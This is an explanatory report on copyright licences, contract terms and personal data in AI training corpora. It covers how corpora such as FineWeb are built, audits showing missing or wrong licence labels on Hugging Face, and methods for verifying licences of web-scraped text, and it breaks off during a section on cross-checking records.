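# Licences and personal data in AI training corpora: missing records and what they mean for reuse

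## What a training corpus contains and who has a say over its use

A training corpus is a collection of text, images or other material that developers assemble to train an AI model. A language model learns by predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one) in the collection, and large collections now contain trillions of tokens. No developer could commission that much writing, so developers gather existing text, mostly from the public web and to a smaller extent from libraries, archives and courts.

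Nearly all the material in a training corpus was made by people other than those who compiled it, for purposes unrelated to AI, and much of it describes people who had no part in making it. Anyone who wants to reuse a corpus therefore has to find out who may permit or forbid the use, and whether the corpus contains information about identifiable people. The records that should settle this are often missing, vague or wrong. Part of the problem is that people expect one licence label to cover questions that fall under several bodies of law.

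### Two ways of building a corpus

A web-scraped corpus usually starts with pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has collected public web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. According to its *About* page, the crawler obeys robots.txt (a file where a site's owner lists what crawlers should not access) and saves the server's full response for each page. It publishes a new crawl about once a month. Common Crawl announced that the October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages.

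Raw pages make poor training material, so a second group normally turns them into a corpus. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) documented this work step by step in *The FineWeb Datasets*. They began with 96 crawls from Common Crawl and extracted the text from the raw pages, because they found too many menus and too much boilerplate in the plain text that Common Crawl supplies. They blocked adult sites, kept only pages that a classifier scored as English, and removed repetitive or low-quality text, which left about 36 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates within each crawl reduced that to 20 trillion, and further quality filters reduced it to 15 trillion. To choose among possible filters, they trained more than 70 small models and compared the scores. None of these steps sorted pages by owner. The group published the resulting corpus under ODC-By, an open licence for databases.

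*Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes an archival corpus built from Harvard Library books that Google began scanning in 2006. Google's system listed 1,075,899 volumes, and the team retrieved 1,004,977 of them, each with page images, a catalogue record and text extracted from the images by optical character recognition (OCR). They cleaned up the text where they could. They also checked the volumes against the rights database of HathiTrust, a digital library that many research libraries share, and published the 983,004 that they believed to be in the public domain. *Institutional Books* (2026) describes a follow-up release, a further processed version with 217 billion tokens.

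Smaller archives are used in the same way. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) took scans from the Utrecht archives, ran the text recognition themselves and dropped documents whose text was poorly recognised.

A scanned book comes with a catalogue record, because a librarian needed one to shelve it, while a scraped web page comes with its address, the date of capture and whatever its owner wrote on it.

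### One page, five layers

In an invented example, a member of a forum for owners of old canal boats posts four paragraphs on repairing a cast-iron stove. Below them is somebody else's photograph of the stove, with a credit line and a Creative Commons licence (CC BY). The post ends by saying that a retired woman two moorings down has spare parts, and gives her mobile number. The forum's footer links to terms of use that forbid automated copying. Common Crawl copies the page, and a research group extracts it and publishes it with several billion others under an open licence.

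Five layers of rules bear on that page:

1. copyright in each work on it;
2. contract terms attached to getting a copy;
3. the licence on the collection;
4. legal exceptions that allow use without a licence;
5. the law that protects the people whom the material describes.

They are largely independent. A developer can be in the clear on four of them and in trouble on the fifth.

### Copyright, and what a missing licence means

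In most countries, copyright applies automatically once someone fixes a creative work in tangible form, according to the FAQ of Creative Commons, the nonprofit that publishes the licence on the photograph. The copyright holder then has the exclusive right to copy, distribute and adapt the work, with certain exceptions. On the boat forum, the post and the photograph are separate works with different owners. The phone number is a fact, which copyright does not protect.

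A licence is a permission, and the post carries none, so the rights holder keeps every right that the law grants. That is what "all rights reserved" means, and it holds whether or not the phrase appears. *Licensing a repository*, a help page on the code-hosting site GitHub, explains that publishing code without a licence gives nobody else the right to reproduce, distribute or adapt it, though programmers often assume the opposite.

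A work with no licence is normally all rights reserved, but there are exceptions. It may be in the public domain because its copyright has expired or never existed. This varies by country. For example, US government works are free of copyright in the United States but may not be elsewhere. The site's terms may also grant limited permissions, as GitHub's do by letting its users view and "fork" (copy within the site) any public repository. Someone who finds a recent page with no licence should still assume all rights are reserved unless they find a reason not to.

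### The main types of licence

Where a holder has given permission, it usually comes in one of a few standard forms.

| Type | Examples | What it allows | What it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | CC BY, MIT | Almost any use, including commercial use and adaptation | Credit, or keeping the notices |
| Share-alike | CC BY-SA | The same | Credit; adaptations that are shared go out under the same or a compatible licence |
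| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC | Copying and adapting for non-commercial purposes | Credit; no use aimed primarily at commercial advantage or payment |
| No-derivatives | CC BY-ND | Copying and passing on the unaltered work, commercially too | Credit; no sharing of adapted versions |
| Public-domain dedication | CC0 | Any use | Nothing |

Licences can also combine these conditions. CC BY-NC-SA, for example, is both non-commercial and share-alike. In its primer on AI training, Creative Commons explains that the credit, share-alike and no-derivatives terms apply only once someone shares the work or an adaptation publicly. The non-commercial term applies to every use that needs copyright permission, including copying inside a company. Compliance with it depends on how the work is used, not on whether the user is a charity or a business.

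Corpus builders differ on which licences they accept as "open" or "permissive". *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) counts CC BY-SA as an open licence and includes text released under it. Van Oort and colleagues exclude such text because a trained model might count as an adaptation of its training data, and would then have to carry the share-alike licence too. They describe the law on that point as unresolved. Both teams exclude non-commercial and no-derivatives material.

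Some labels look like licences but are not. The Public Domain Mark records somebody's belief that a work is already free to use, and the "Rights Statements" that museums and libraries attach to their items serve a similar purpose. Neither is a legal tool, as the University of Minnesota Libraries' *Creative Commons* guide points out, and neither changes what anyone may do with a work. CC0 does, because the rights holder uses it to give up their rights.

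Anyone may copy, sell or adapt the photograph on the forum page with credit, provided that the person who applied the licence had the right to do so. Creative Commons licences don't guarantee that. The licence also covers only the photograph. A program that searches pages for Creative Commons markers would find the credit line and might label the whole page CC BY, including the text about stove repair. Kandpal and colleagues encountered this error when they searched Common Crawl for openly licensed text.

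### Contracts, collection licences and exceptions

The forum's ban on automated copying is a matter of contract, set by the site's operator, who may own none of the posts. According to Creative Commons, someone who downloads a CC-licensed photograph from a site that prohibits downloading may be breaking the site's terms, but does not infringe the licence. Those terms may also not apply to copies of the photograph found elsewhere. Whether terms in a site's footer bind a crawler's operator who never agreed to them depends on the country and the facts.

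Each organisation that passes the data on can add its own terms. In an older, undated version of its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Common Crawl tells users to respect the terms of the crawled sites and not to republish the data unless fair use allows it. In the newer version, it says it imposes as few restrictions as possible, mainly against abusive or illegal use. A developer who relies on these terms should record which version applied on the day of the download.

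Contracts can also restrict material that copyright leaves free, and the Harvard books are the clearest case. Cargnelutti and colleagues selected them because they have no known copyright, but at launch users had to click to accept non-commercial terms for the full text and were asked for contact details. The books' public domain status does not settle what those users agreed to.

The licence that people see at the top of the dataset's page applies to the collection. The research group that packaged the boat forum can license its selection and arrangement of the corpus and, in the EU and a few other places, a separate "database right" that protects the investment in compiling it. It cannot license the stove post, which it does not own. ODC-By, a licence published by Open Data Commons, covers the database and explicitly excludes copyright in the individual contents. Its text gives the example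 of a database of images, each of which could have a separate licence. ODC-By is also a contract, so it can impose duties even in countries without a database right.

A collection's licence does not replace the licences on other people's works in it, even if its wording covers the contents. Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences, unlike ODC-By, covers the contents of a database, but only to the extent that the licensor holds the rights in them. Creative Commons gives the example of someone who gathers share-alike photographs and publishes the set under CC BY. The collection is then under CC BY, but each photograph keeps its share-alike licence.

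*EngGPT2* (2026), a report on a language model, says that FineWeb-2, a multilingual relative of FineWeb, has an ODC-By licence that permits research and commercial use, subject to Common Crawl's terms. This is correct for the collection, but readers could easily take the licence to cover the roughly five billion documents inside, whose status it leaves open.

None of this makes training on the stove post unlawful, because the law permits some copying without the rights holder's agreement. Examples include fair use in the United States and the EU's exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material), which lets rights holders opt out in machine-readable form. Unlike the other layers, an exception removes the need for a copyright licence, so the licence's conditions no longer apply. Creative Commons' *CC License Guidance* explains that choosing a stricter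 licence to keep AI developers out has no effect on uses that fall outside copyright.

So the missing licence on the post may not matter if a copyright exception applies, but exceptions cover particular acts in particular countries. A rule that allows copying a page to train a model does not necessarily allow republishing it in a downloadable corpus. A copyright exception also might not release a developer from a contract.

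### The person with the phone number

The retired woman wrote and licensed nothing on the page, and may not know it exists. None of the people described so far can give permission on her behalf, including the member who posted her number, the photographer and the research group. Creative Commons states that its licences do not affect privacy rights that the licensor does not hold, and Open Data Commons lists privacy and data protection among the rights that may separately cover a database's contents. A copyright exception does not help either, because it does not override privacy or data protection law. The phone number needs more care than anything else on the page, although it is the only item there without copyright.

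*Personal data* is a legal term, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. *PII*, or personally identifiable information, is in practice an engineer's term for a list of things to search for, such as names, phone numbers, email addresses and identity numbers. People often use the two terms interchangeably.

The legal category of personal data is much wider than PII. Most PII lists would cover the woman's phone number on the forum page, but none would cover the facts that she is retired, moors her boat two places along and has stove parts to sell. Anyone who knows the canal could identify her from those facts, so they are personal data too. So is what the post reveals about the member who wrote it, if his username and mooring are enough to trace him. A PII search can also flag details that are not personal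 data. A boatyard's switchboard number, for example, has the same format as a private mobile number but may reveal nothing about any person.

The phrase "PII removed" on a dataset's page therefore means that someone chose a list of identifiers and ran a detector for them. The list can be as short as the one for the FineWeb datasets, which covers email addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). *EngGPT2* warns that names and phone numbers may remain in FineWeb-2. The same masking would have left the woman's mobile number in the post. Even a detector that caught the number would have left the details about the mooring, the retirement and the stove parts.

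## Why licence and personal-data records are missing or wrong

The canal forum page carried fairly good information about itself, including the photograph's credit line and a link to the site's terms. Very little of that information reaches a developer who trains a model on the page two years later. People usually lose it unintentionally, in stages, as they extract the text, merge it with other collections, upload the result and copy it again.

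### From the page to the corpus

Evidence of rights is first lost during text extraction. Corpus builders such as Penedo and colleagues want an extractor that removes menus and boilerplate. Copyright notices, credit lines and links to terms of use resemble boilerplate because they are short, sit at the edge of the page and recur across the site. An extractor that is good at finding prose therefore tends to discard them too. The page's address normally survives, so someone can still check the original page if it remains online.

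Even when a licence notice survives, a corpus that stores one record per page can't accurately describe a page whose parts have different terms. If a forum page contains a photograph licensed under CC BY and posts with no licence, recording "CC BY" wrongly applies the licence to the posts, while leaving the record blank omits the photographer's permission.

The same problem occurs on a larger scale when people merge whole datasets. AboutCode's public catalogue of licence texts includes the notice from one such merger. The compilers explain that some of the data is under CC0 and MIT and that other parts come from public datasets with no explicit licence, so they release everything for research and non-commercial use only. This label is well meant but fits none of the parts. CC0 and MIT both allow commercial use, and the compilers have no right to license the unlicensed parts for any purpose.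 They did disclose the mixture, which a "non-commercial" tag alone would have hidden.

Licence laundering is the usual name for labelling a work with too permissive a licence. Kandpal and colleagues use the term when someone, typically not the rights holder, redistributes a copyrighted work under an incorrect licence. They accepted only sources where they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the licence information, which ruled out OpenAlex (a catalogue of research papers), YouTube Commons (a set of video transcripts) and a collection of Hacker News posts on the data-sharing site Kaggle. They also point to openly licensed datasets of text written by models that had trained on unlicensed material. "Laundering" implies intent, which is hard to see from the outside. Much of what the audits below found looks more like people choosing a licence out of habit.

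### The licence field on the hosting site

Many of these collections are uploaded to Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing AI models and datasets. Uploaders describe their work in a "card", a text file with a header of machine-readable fields, including the licence. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) analysed 760,460 models and 175,000 datasets from the site in *An Empirical Analysis of Machine Learning Model and Dataset Documentation*. They note that people write the cards mostly by hand, which can lead to mistakes and gaps, and that developers often give licence compliance a low priority, partly because enforcement is limited.

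Most uploaders leave the licence field empty. Stalnaker and colleagues found that 65.0% of models and 74.7% of datasets on Hugging Face had no recognisable licence tag. RedMonk's *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), a software analyst firm's scan of about 2.9 million models, found that almost 70% had no licence. The site had nearly four times as many models by then, and the share without a licence had not fallen.

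Whether a dataset's licence is recorded depends a lot on the design of the hosting site's form. Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025), in *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, examined the 25 most popular datasets on each of four hosting sites. They found a description of the licence or terms of use for 48% of the datasets on Hugging Face, 68% on Kaggle, and all of those on OpenML and the UCI repository. Information tended to be present only where the site had a field for it. They measured only whether an entry existed, so even a field that everyone fills in can still contain guesses.

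Hugging Face also suggests a longer template for the text of a dataset card. Its designers filled each section with the placeholder "More Information Needed" to encourage people to replace it (*Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, 2021). But Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues found that 71.5% of the datasets on the site in July 2022 still had no card (*The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, 2023). They also read a sample of 321 cards and found that only 41% had anything under licensing.

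These numbers are less alarming than they look because many undocumented datasets are rarely used. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) found that only 30.9% of 24,065 datasets had non-empty cards in March 2023, but the datasets with non-empty cards accounted for 95.0% of downloads. However, the later audits found that some of the most heavily used datasets also lack a licence.

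The accuracy of an entry in the field also depends on what the uploader knows. RedMonk cites models that carry an Apache licence although their makers trained them using Llama, whose licence does not allow this. Other publishers use a "Modified MIT License" whose changes mean it is no longer the MIT licence. These models usually appear on the site under "Other", which is accurate but gives readers very little information.

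### Relabelling and later changes

A licence label can change each time a work is re-released. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the licences of models with those of the software projects that use them. In 35.5% of cases, the model had restrictive terms but the project had a permissive licence. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, a study of two million models, reports that when people adapt one model from another, the licence also tends to move from restrictive or commercial terms towards permissive or copyleft ones (copyleft is the software equivalent of share-alike), sometimes against the terms of the original.

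Almost from the start, the Books3 dataset circulated under an MIT licence, although the rights holders of its 196,640 books had given no permission. The books came from Bibliotik, a pirate library. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) names Anthropic's Claude, LLaMA and BloombergGPT among the models trained on the dataset. Each was released under its developer's own terms, so users who read those terms would not have seen the MIT label or learned that it was baseless. The Danish Rights Alliance forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023, when the models already existed. Anthropic later paid $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over pirated books.

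A correct label can also go out of date. Kandpal and colleagues note that copyright owners may change the licence on their work. An old copy and the current page can therefore show different licences, each correct at the time. Someone who received a work under a Creative Commons licence keeps that permission after the owner stops offering it, but may have to prove what the page showed on the day they took the copy.

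### The 2023 audit

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was the first large check of licence labels against the licences dataset authors had chosen. A team of lawyers and machine-learning researchers traced 1,858 datasets from 44 popular collections, all intended for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an already trained model to particular tasks or to following instructions. For each dataset, they gathered the licences reported on GitHub, Hugging Face and the research index Papers with Code, and in the accompanying paper. They then looked for a licence that the dataset's authors had given to the data itself, rather than to the code published with it, and sorted the results by permitted use. The journal version, *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and Chen, 2024), reports licence omission rates of more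 than 70% and error rates of more than 50%.

Those two figures overlap, because a missing label counts as an error when the authors had chosen a licence. The full counts for Hugging Face are more useful for judging how reliable a given label is.

| Label on Hugging Face | Datasets | Authors allowed commercial use | No licence found | Authors allowed only non-commercial or academic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
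| Commercial use allowed | 462 | 176 | 164 | 122 |
| None | 1,289 | 677 | 395 | 217 |
| Non-commercial or academic only | 107 | 3 | 11 | 93 |

Hugging Face and the annotators disagreed on the licences of 1,203 datasets. In most of these cases (894), Hugging Face listed no licence even though the dataset's authors had stated one. Those licences were usually permissive, so the missing entries hid permission to reuse the data.

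The annotators could confirm only 38% of the permissive labels, and in 122 cases the dataset's creators had limited it to non-commercial or academic use. Mahari and colleagues attribute the overly permissive labels to contributors who often mistook the licence on a repository's code for a licence on its data. Restrictive labels were far more reliable. The annotators confirmed 93 of 107, probably because few people would choose "non-commercial" out of habit.

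The audit is an imperfect guide to today's corpora because it is three years old and covers no pre-training corpora. Five of the 44 collections supplied 1,711 of the datasets, so one mistake about a collection could appear in the counts hundreds of times. The annotators also treated OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, though those terms are a contract and may not bind someone who got the data from a third party.

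Researchers also disagree about what a blank licence field means. Mahari and colleagues argue that the compiler of an unlicensed dataset has imposed no conditions, so developers can often treat it as commercially usable, depending on the country and how much risk they will accept. Jewitt and colleagues take a blank to mean that the creator reserves all rights. The answer depends largely on whether the compiler has any copyright to reserve, which Mahari and colleagues say has to be judged case by case. A compiler who wrote 5,000 original questions probably has a copyright in them, but one who copied 5,000 forum posts has little or none. The rights that matter then belong to the people who wrote the posts, whatever the compiler entered in the licence field.

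### The audits of 2026

Two newer audits follow material past the dataset and into models and software. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (February 2026), Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues examined whether material labelled with a permissive licence comes with the documents that licence requires. They started from the metadata of every model on Hugging Face, linked models to the training datasets their publishers declared, and searched GitHub for applications whose Python code loads those models. This produced 124,278 chains from dataset to model to application. In 28,724 of them, the dataset, model and application all carried an MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause label. These licences require anyone who passes the material on to include the licence text and the copyright notice, so the team checked the files for both with a licence scanner.

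Jewitt and colleagues found the full licence text for 3.5% of the datasets, 4.2% of the models and 91.9% of the applications. Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Of 462 datasets and models from 15 prominent publishers, seven had both the licence text and a copyright notice. Jewitt and colleagues suspect that the two sites' conventions explain the gap. GitHub users expect a separate licence file in every project, while Hugging Face users choose a licence tag for the dataset or model card and don't add a file. The scanner read only files whose names made them likely to contain licence information, but a comparison with full scans of 1,089 repositories suggests that it missed too little to change the overall findings.

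The team also checked whether copyright notices are passed on from datasets to models and from models to applications. Starting with the few datasets and models that had complete paperwork, they found the dataset's notice in the model in 16 of 58 cases, and the model's notice in the application in 121 of 2,104 (5.75%). The sample of 58 is too small to give a precise rate, but the figure for applications is reliable enough.

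Jewitt and colleagues, who stress that they are not lawyers, say that reuse may fall outside the licence if the required text is missing. But an owner who deliberately chose "MIT" from a menu would have trouble denying that they meant to give permission. The greater risk is that the owner never chose the MIT label, which is hard to rule out without a licence file or a named copyright holder. The finding doesn't carry over to text under Creative Commons licences, which the audit excluded and which allow a link in place of the full licence text.

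The July audit, *Don't Trust the Label*, tracks licence labels. Its leading example is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts sentences into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meaning. The model has an Apache-2.0 label on Hugging Face, and Jewitt and colleagues found 1,656 GitHub applications that use it. The model's publishers declare 21 training datasets, of which nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms.

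The Apache label may still be valid. The publishers can license whatever rights they hold in the model, and it is unsettled whether a share-alike term on a dataset applies to a model trained on it. The nine blanks don't necessarily mean that permission was refused, either. In the 2023 audit, dataset authors had stated a licence elsewhere for more than two thirds of the datasets that were blank on Hugging Face. But a developer who relies on the label still doesn't know the terms of those 12 datasets and would have to look each one up.

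Jewitt and colleagues then measured how common such cases are. They sorted licences into seven categories and followed them along 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application, covering 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Where the dataset had none, the model trained on it had a definite licence in 88.8% of cases. The most prolific tenth of the unlicensed datasets account for 89.5% of these changes. For example, ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs with no declared licence, was used to train 243 models in the sample, 208 of which carry a licence.

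In the remaining 87,639 chains, all three links had a licence, and the team checked whether the dataset's licence category still appeared at the end of the chain. Permissive labels did in 95.1% of chains. Every category that carries real obligations did in less than 7%, including share-alike terms, which were kept in 739 of 15,678 chains. Wukong100m's owners released the dataset for non-commercial use without derivatives, but none of the 89 models trained on it lists that restriction.

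Habit could explain the contrast between 95.1% and 7%. If nearly everyone puts a permissive licence on their software by default, permissive labels will persist whether or not anybody checked the dataset, and all other labels will disappear. The audit's own data fits that explanation, since 93.1% of copyleft labels on datasets became permissive labels on models. The 95.1% is therefore not evidence that developers take care with permissive material. The low figures do show that a restriction on a dataset is very unlikely to be visible two steps later.

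The "unknown" category behind the 62.3% figure includes entries such as "other", some of which stand for custom licences that a publisher chose deliberately. The figure also counts chains, so popular items appear many times. With 21 datasets and 1,656 applications, all-MiniLM-L6-v2 alone could account for up to 34,776 chains, or 15% of the total. The percentage therefore describes how often a user of popular models will meet a gap in the records, not the share of datasets that have one.

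Both audits cover a small share of the models on Hugging Face, because each chain must include a model whose publisher lists its training data. In the February paper, Jewitt and colleagues counted 136,890 such models out of 1,922,385 in August 2025, or 7.1%, but their discussion of limitations quotes about 14%, from a 2024 study by Federica Pepe and colleagues. The 7.1% is the better figure to use because it is newer and comes from a count of the whole site, and the July paper gives no other. Once the team also required a link to a working application, 5,556 models were left in July, about 0.3% of the August 2025 total. Publishers who disclose their data may be more or less careful than the rest, and the audits cannot show which.

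The chains also begin at the dataset's label, so the count leaves out anything lost earlier, when someone extracted the text or merged the sources. For a web-scraped corpus, the true loss is therefore larger.

Finally, a lost licence label is not by itself a breach of the licence. Both audits compare labels and do not assess anyone's legal position. A copyright exception may have covered the training, or the dataset's share-alike term may never have taken effect. A breach is especially doubtful when the label is lost between model and application, because a program can load a model by name and have the user's computer download it from Hugging Face. The MIT licence on such a program covers its own code, and its author may never have distributed the model.

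### Filling in the blanks by prediction

Some researchers have tried to predict missing labels. Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models on Hugging Face, more than half of which had no licence entry. Nearly every model comes with a configuration file that software needs to load it. The team trained classifiers on the models' tags and the names of the settings in these files, then used the classifiers to fill in missing fields for 167,089 models.

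Adding the predicted licences more than doubled the number of chains of related models whose licences could be traced, from 60,965 to 131,356. The share of licence patterns with an incompatibility rose only slightly, from 34.8% to 36.8%. The most common conflict, at about 40% of conflicts, was a non-commercial model with a descendant licensed for commercial use. Next came models that dropped an AI-specific licence's restrictions on use and models that replaced a share-alike licence with a different one.

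Ajibode and colleagues conclude that missing metadata hides many licence conflicts but doesn't much affect the conflict rate. The first claim is plausible, but the second is weaker because the classifiers were trained on labelled models, so the licences they predict will tend to reproduce those models' patterns, including their conflicts. A predicted licence is also only an estimate based on similar models and grants no permission. It is best used to help reviewers decide which models to investigate first.

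### Why personal data is recorded even less often

Personal data is documented even less often than licences. Rondina and colleagues found a description of the licence or terms for 79 of the 100 popular datasets they studied, but information about confidentiality for only four. Thirty-eight of the datasets concerned people. About 15% of these had documentation on whether individuals or groups could be identified, and 5% had documentation on whether people had consented to the collection. Only one had a description of how sensitive its data was.

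The Hugging Face template, which Yang and colleagues reproduce, does have a subsection called "Personal and Sensitive Information", one of 17. It is for stating whether the dataset contains data that might be considered sensitive, such as racial or ethnic origin, finances or health. The subsection belongs to the part on how the dataset was created, which Lang Oreamuno and colleagues found filled in on 17% of their sampled cards. The wording can also lead people to leave out personal data. Someone describing the canal forum could honestly answer "no" because the page contains nothing about anyone's health, money or ethnicity, even though it includes a retired woman's mobile number.

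*Data Cards* (2022), a template from Google, goes further by having compilers record which fields might contain sensitive or personally identifiable information, whether they collected it intentionally, and what they did to handle it and reduce the risks. This works well for a table, where a compiler can point to the column of email addresses, but a web-scraped corpus has a single text field, and the personal information could be anywhere in it.

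*TEDI* (2025), a scheme for comparing dataset documentation, contains a more suitable set of questions. They cover the proportion of privacy-sensitive content, how the compilers identified it, how they verified the result and how uncertain the estimate is. Answering any of them takes more work than filling in a licence field. Somebody has already chosen the licence, so a compiler can copy it from the original page in a few seconds, though they may copy it wrongly. To find out how many private phone numbers a corpus contains, a team has to run detectors over the text, check samples by hand and estimate what the detectors missed, then repeat the process for the next version.

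The team also has little to gain from disclosure. Mahari and colleagues think that developers say less about their sources partly because attribution is laborious and partly because growing copyright scrutiny makes a full list of sources risky. The same reasoning applies to personal data, probably more strongly. A team that reports private phone numbers in 2% of its documents has put in writing that it knew about them, and will have to remove them or explain why it did not. If it leaves the subsection blank, it does what most other teams on the site do.

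Outsiders also press harder for licence records than for personal-data records. A company's lawyers usually want to see a licence before they approve a dataset, and rights holders have organisations that look for infringement and sue. The woman with the stove parts doesn't know that the corpus exists. These explanations are inferences from the incentives, because the documentation studies counted blank sections but did not ask the compilers why they had left them blank. A blank section is not evidence that a corpus is free of personal data, and neither is the word "none" unless the compilers describe what they searched for.

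## Checking the licence of web-scraped text

Licence labels go missing or change each time people copy material, so anyone who needs to know the terms of a web-scraped corpus has to work back from the label towards the pages. Nobody can read several billion pages. Reviewers mostly judge whole sources and whole domains, and save close reading for the sites that supply most of the text. The check has seven steps:

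1. Separate the licence on the collection from the licences on the documents.
2. For each source, find out who attached the licence label and whether they own the text.
3. Search the pages for licence marks, and note where on the page each mark stands.
4. Read the largest domains by hand.
5. Compare the result with other records, if there are any.
6. Read the sites' opt-out signals.
7. Decide what to do with text whose status is still unknown.

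The first two steps need no software and can rule out an entire source, so they should come before any processing.

### The licence on the collection

Kandpal and colleagues point to three large web corpora, Dolma, FineWeb and TxT360, whose ODC-By licence covers the collection but does not state the terms of the individual pages. A reviewer's notes on such a corpus need two entries, "collection: ODC-By" and "documents: not stated".

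Model reports often give only the licence for a dataset as a collection, which may not cover the text in it. *ufakzeka-1* (2026), a report on a small Turkish language model, lists web corpora under ODC-By and Wikipedia text under CC BY-SA. It describes them all as licensed for commercial use, although only Wikipedia's licence covers the text itself.

Treating a collection's licence as if it covered the pages inside can make a model seem more open than it is. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares its model, Soofi S, with a strict proposed standard under which every training token must be redistributable. The developers conclude that Soofi S falls short in one component, a commercially licensed corpus that supplies 1.3% of the tokens in the first training phase. But they also trained it on general web corpora such as HPLT, and the licence on a corpus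 doesn't make the pages in it redistributable. The shortfall under the proposed standard is therefore probably much larger than 1.3%.

Gienapp, Schlatt and colleagues (2025), in *The German Commons*, excluded any dataset whose open licence covers only the aggregation or the metadata, which ruled out most web-crawled corpora.

### Who attached the label

Kandpal and colleagues rejected three sources over licence laundering, each for a different reason. They consider the licence information in OpenAlex, a third-party index, inaccurate. Hacker News posts have no open licence, so the person who uploaded them to Kaggle had none to pass on. YouTube lets any uploader choose CC BY, even for a film that somebody else made, and the YouTube Commons dataset relies on those choices.

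They still used YouTube, by hand-picking more than 2,000 channels that publish their own material under CC BY and transcribing over 1.1 million videos. YouTube Commons has 2,063,066 videos, according to *Common Corpus* (2025), which describes a larger collection that includes it. Checking channels is far less work than checking each video, and it still produced more than half as many videos as YouTube Commons has.

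Kandpal and colleagues also checked who had attached the licence label in other sources. Volunteers have archived about 330,000 openly licensed wikis. The team dropped those that looked like collections of song lyrics or transcripts, because a fan who types out a song cannot license it. They kept open-access books only if the opening or closing pages contained a recognised licence statement, rather than relying on the catalogue alone.

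Gienapp and colleagues instead relied on the type of provider. Their corpus has 154.6 billion tokens from 41 sources, with a licence tag on every document. They accepted providers' licences without auditing them, and limited the risk by using only established providers, such as national libraries, academic institutions, government agencies and verified open-source platforms. This approach is reasonable for German court decisions and parliamentary papers, which are exempt from copyright anyway. It is weaker for YouTube Commons, which supplies 14.5 billion tokens (9.4% of the corpus), because YouTube is an established platform but anyone can upload a video there and choose its licence.

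### Licence marks on the page

For general web pages, the evidence of the licence is on the page itself. To build the web part of the Common Pile, Kandpal and colleagues searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots, about half of those available, for CC BY, CC BY-SA and CC0 marks. They used a regular expression (a text pattern) to find the marks.

The pattern search wrongly matches many pages. A licence mark may apply to only one picture on a page, as on the canal forum. *Common Corpus* quotes an older warning about blogs on which every photo or article has a different Creative Commons licence. The search also misses many sites that show their licence as an image badge, with no text to match. Some owners write terms such as "MIT-ish terms", or put "All rights reserved" next to "CC-BY", and pattern matching can't establish what they meant. Kandpal and colleagues say they have not found a reliable automatic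 method.

The structure of a page can help show what a licence link covers. Van Oort and colleagues describe a tool, C5, that parses each page's HTML and records whether the licence link is in the header, footer, body or hidden metadata. It also records whether a page has conflicting licences, and ranks the candidates by how likely they are to cover the whole page, placing a link in the metadata above one in the body. On the canal forum, C5 would show that the only licence link is in the body, and a reviewer could then discard the page. C5 collected 147.7 million documents in eight languages from seven Common Crawl snapshots.

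The position of a licence statement on a page is only a clue to what it covers, though. Van Oort and colleagues give the example of a footer stating that the website's icons are under CC BY. The statement is where a site-wide licence would be, but it doesn't cover any of the text.

### Reading the largest domains

Kandpal and colleagues then ranked the domains by amount of text and checked the first 1,000 by hand. They kept the 537 on which the Creative Commons licence applied to all the text and rejected the other 463, although the pattern search had found a licence mark on their pages too. This failure rate is the best available measure of the pattern search's reliability, but it counts domains rather than pages and covers only the largest ones.

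Checking the domains with the most text makes sense because a few domains hold much of it, and one licence decision can cover thousands of pages. The drawback is that the team dropped all smaller sites, including any with a suitable licence.

A reviewer who opens one of these domains has to check that the site's licence statement covers the text and that the site has the right to give that licence, either because its staff wrote the text or because contributors agreed to the terms. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, has that right because its users' posts are available under CC BY-SA. Checking a random sample of pages from the accepted domains would then give an error rate, which a list of approved domains alone can't provide.

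Van Oort and colleagues wanted no false positives, so they removed every domain that had anything other than CC BY, CC0 or a public domain mark. They kept only pages with the licence mark in the header or footer, and checked by hand each domain with more than 250,000 words. Of the 2.76 billion tokens of Dutch in C5, about 37 million words remained, or roughly 1.5%. Some of that loss comes from rejecting share-alike text, which excludes Wikipedia, and the starting figure includes duplicates.

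### Cross-checking other records, and the dispute over OpenAlex

Unlike most web pages, research papers have several records of their licence that appear independent. *Lit2Vec* (Amiri, Mohammad Jafari and colleagues, 2026) used these records to fill gaps in the licence data of a chemistry corpus. It looked up each paper in Crossref, where publishers report their terms; Unpaywall, which gathers licences from publishers and repositories; and OpenAlex. It kept a paper only if at least two services gave the same licence and the third did not contradict them.

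Of 1,074,638 full-text papers, 89.9% had licence information in at least one service and 49.5% in all three. The rule left 582,683 papers, or 60.4% of those that remained after the earlier processing. Amiri and colleagues report that all of these papers passed the licence validation with no conflicts, but this adds no information because they had already removed every paper with a conflict.

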